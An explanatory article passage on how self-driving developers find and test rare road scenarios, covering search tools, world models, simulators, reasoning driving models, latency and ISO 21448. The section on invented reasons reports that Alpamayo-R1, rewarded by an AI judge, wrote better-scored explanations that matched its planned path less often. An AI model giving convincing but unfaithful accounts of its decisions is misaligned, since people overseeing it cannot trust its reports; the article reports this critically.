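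Such a tool can still save a lot of work. If a category appears in 50 of 345,000 images, someone browsing at random finds one in every 6,900 images. If the first 50 search results include 18% of those 50 images, then nine of the results, or about one in six, show the category. The tool is useful for collecting examples but poor at showing that none remain. In 2022 Intel advertised that Mobileye could search 200 petabytes of driving data and deliver thousands of results within seconds, even for extremely rare conditions. That claim doesn't cover how many of the results were correct or how many scenes the search missed.

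A search also requires someone to think of the query. Mobileye's tool, Meteor, tries to automate this step. It examines a failure, proposes a cause in words, and searches for similar scenes. In one example, it suggested that a detector needed to see a person's head, torso and legs, and it searched for phrases such as "torso visible, no legs". If the detector does much worse than average on the results, Meteor accepts the explanation and adds those scenes to the training. The aim is to minimise the error on the worst scenario that the tool can name, instead of the average error:

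minimise over networks: max over scenarios s of (average error on variations of s).

This directly addresses the case of the fallen motorcyclist, because a scene no longer counts for less when it is rare. But *Driving The Long Tail* reports no test results. Meteor also starts from failures on the training set, so it can't investigate a kind of failure that no labelled example has exposed.

Motional used a vision-language model to rate clips for difficulty, and human experts confirmed about 82% of those it chose. A clip had to show something unusual that changed how the car drove, so the selection would leave out a clip in which the driver overlooked a person and carried on as before. The events also aren't especially rare. Kannan (2026), in *Cracking the Long-Tail Code in Autonomous Driving with nuReasoning*, writes that Motional took the 20,000 clips from 10,000 hours of driving, an average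 of one every half hour.

### Generated scenes and world models

Developers can generate scenes they have not recorded. Some simulators rebuild a recorded street in three dimensions, so that the simulated car can take a slightly different path from the one the real car took. A world model, a network that has learned from video how scenes develop, produces new images in response to a description or to the car's actions.

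Waymo announced such a model in February 2026. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates matching camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an elephant on the road. Because Genie 3 learned from a huge range of videos, it can depict things that Waymo's cars have never recorded. The announcement gives no figures for how much training on such scenes reduces failures on real roads. Mobileye also generates road debris and changes the weather or time of day in a scene, but it has not published results either.

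A simulator can reveal failures that its makers didn't expect. Engineers might know about fog, wheelchairs and oncoming headlights but not that their software fails when all three occur together. Testing random combinations can expose this. But the elements being combined must come from training data or from an engineer. If one in ten million training videos shows a person in a horse costume, a world model sampled at random will rarely produce one. An engineer can ask for the costume, but only after thinking of it. The model may also draw the scene convincingly but get the lidar returns from the fabric wrong, and a detector trained on that data could learn the error instead of learning to recognize the costume.

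Simulated people and cars may also behave unrealistically. In AlpaSim, the simulator NVIDIA used for its driving model, other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the simulated car does, so a pedestrian doesn't jump back from an approaching car. NVIDIA also excludes events in which the car strays more than 4 metres from the original path, because the images become unreliable at that distance. A sharp swerve around an obstacle could easily exceed that limit.

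These limits also apply to the rule of three. If software passes 3,000 simulated scenes with a person lying in the road, its failure rate in the simulator is probably below one in 1,000. To apply that figure to real roads, a company needs separate evidence that the software responds the same way to simulated and real scenes. It can collect that evidence only for kinds of scene it has also recorded on real roads.

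### Reasoning models

A vision-language model is trained on internet data that includes mattresses, floods and carnival costumes, so it may correctly interpret an odd scene that appears in no driving data. A vision-language-action model adds a part that plans the car's path. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo-R1 on 700,000 video segments with short explanations linking the driver's actions to what was visible, such as slowing because pedestrians were crossing. Huang and colleagues trained their model, nuVLA, on descriptions of where things are, reasons for the driver's decision, and judgements about what would have happened otherwise.

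The table compares each model with a version that learned only from driven paths. For the path error, lower is better.

| Model and measure | Without explanations | With explanations | Where measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuVLA, planning score out of 100 | 64.98 | 73.09 | 1,000 held-out recorded clips |
| Alpamayo-R1, path error | 0.994 m | 0.868 m | Held-out difficult recordings |
| Alpamayo-R1, left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 | 75 simulated scenes |
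| Alpamayo-R1, close encounter | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 | 75 simulated scenes |

The developers ran all these tests on their own models. Tests on recordings can't show whether a model recovers from its own mistakes, because the planned path has no effect on what happens next. NVIDIA's path error also counts only the best of six proposed paths, chosen with knowledge of what the human driver did, which a car doesn't have when it must choose a path itself.

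The simulation results are weaker than NVIDIA's summary suggests. The summary reports a 25% reduction in close encounters, but that is a drop from 4% to 3% of 75 scenes, or about one scene. When only encounters that were the car's fault are counted, the average distance between failures was practically the same, at 0.86 and 0.87 kilometres. The reduction in how often the car left the road is more convincing. NVIDIA also says that it drove the model successfully on urban roads, but a demonstration doesn't show how often the model would fail in rare situations.

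General knowledge alone was of limited use to the models. In the nuReasoning tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 69% of multiple-choice questions about the layout of a scene correctly, but it located objects accurately enough only 2.4% of the time. A much smaller model reached 52% after training on nuReasoning. An Alpamayo model that hadn't trained on it scored 50.45 for planning, below every model that had. Different cameras may explain part of this gap, and its collision-avoidance score was similar to those of two conventional planners. Still, the benefit seems to depend on labelled examples of unusual driving, which still have to be found.

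The held-out clips also don't test the model on new kinds of event. They come from the same four cities and the same selection process as the training clips. To test whether reasoning helps with an unfamiliar kind of event, researchers would have to exclude one kind from training, for example every clip with an animal, and then test the model on the excluded clips.

### Delays and invented reasons

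Huang and colleagues trained a version of nuVLA to write out an explanation before planning. It took 1,712 milliseconds per decision, compared with 202 for the version that planned directly. A car at 30 mph travels 23 metres in the longer time and less than 3 in the shorter. The version that wrote explanations also scored slightly lower (70.23 against 70.91). The explanations helped during training, but writing them out while driving brought no measurable gain.

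NVIDIA reports a delay of 99 milliseconds for Alpamayo-R1 in its road tests. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the public version took about four seconds to produce a single path on a powerful desktop computer, which the researchers called impractical for real-time use. This doesn't disprove NVIDIA's figure, because the hardware and setup differ, but it shows that speed depends on more than the model. The researchers cut the time for six paths from 13.3 to 4.1 seconds by sharing one explanation among several paths and removing wasted computing steps. A slow model can still advise a faster one, as in Waymo's design. It might recognise a burning vehicle 200 metres ahead soon enough to help, but not a crate that has just fallen off a lorry.

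The explanations can also be wrong. *Alpamayo-R1* warns that a model trained to imitate explanations may cite causes that aren't in the scene, because it learns to predict plausible words. In one example, the model overlooked construction barriers and described the situation as straightforward. After this imitation training, an automatic check found that the model's stated decision matched its planned path in only 62% of cases.

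NVIDIA then rewarded the model for explanations that another AI model judged to be good. The explanations' average score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but their agreement with the car's path fell to 53% and the path error grew slightly. When NVIDIA also rewarded consistency between explanation and path, agreement rose to 85%. A convincing explanation is therefore poor evidence that the car will do the right thing.

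Even the explanations used for training are partly guesswork. In nuReasoning, a language model wrote them after being shown what the driver did next, so it could justify the decision in hindsight. Human reviewers agreed with 85% of its first explanations of decisions and 76% of its first judgements about alternatives. They corrected the errors they found, but they could not know what the driver was thinking.

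### Asking a person

Robotaxi companies already let their cars contact a remote assistant in situations the software can't handle. Koopman sees this as an admission that training won't cover the rare cases. He doesn't object to it, but he says the car must detect when it needs help, and the assistant must understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve the problem, and not make a mistake that the car can't correct.

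The hardest part of remote help is knowing when a car should request it, because networks can be wrong with high confidence about unfamiliar things. Help can also come too late, as it did in the Cruise crash, even though staff connected within five seconds. Remote help suits a car stopped at a confusing road closure much better than one approaching a person at 30 mph. A power cut or an earthquake could also make hundreds of cars request help at once.

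### What ISO 21448 asks for

ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken. Uber's software, for example, was working as designed when it assumed that unidentified objects would stay still. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them.

For known hazardous scenarios, the developer can improve the software, add a sensor or restrict where the car may drive, and then test the result. The developer has to find unknown scenarios before fixing them, so the standard calls for a search, using methods such as long road tests, randomised simulation and expert analysis, and for continued monitoring once the cars are in use. The developer must also set a limit for the remaining risk and give evidence that the system meets it. The standard doesn't require the developer to eliminate every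 unknown hazard, and it doesn't set a single risk limit for all systems.

A company could support such a claim by publishing the Good-Turing estimate for situations that its cars handled badly. The estimate should fall over time while the driving area and the rules for sorting situations stay the same, and someone outside the company should do the sorting. Before entering a new city, the company could also predict how many new kinds of failure it will find there. If it finds many more than it predicted, its estimate for the next city deserves little trust.

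All this assumes that the log contains the failures, but the log leaves out people the software never registered. Two independent reviews of the same recordings can help estimate how many hazards were missed. Suppose human reviewers find 80 hazards and a separate search tool finds 60, with 40 in common. The reviewers found two-thirds of the tool's hazards, so they probably found about two-thirds of all hazards, which makes the total about 120. Together the two reviews found 100, leaving about 20 that both missed. If some hazards are hard for both people and software to spot, such as a dark figure on an unlit road, the number missed is higher.
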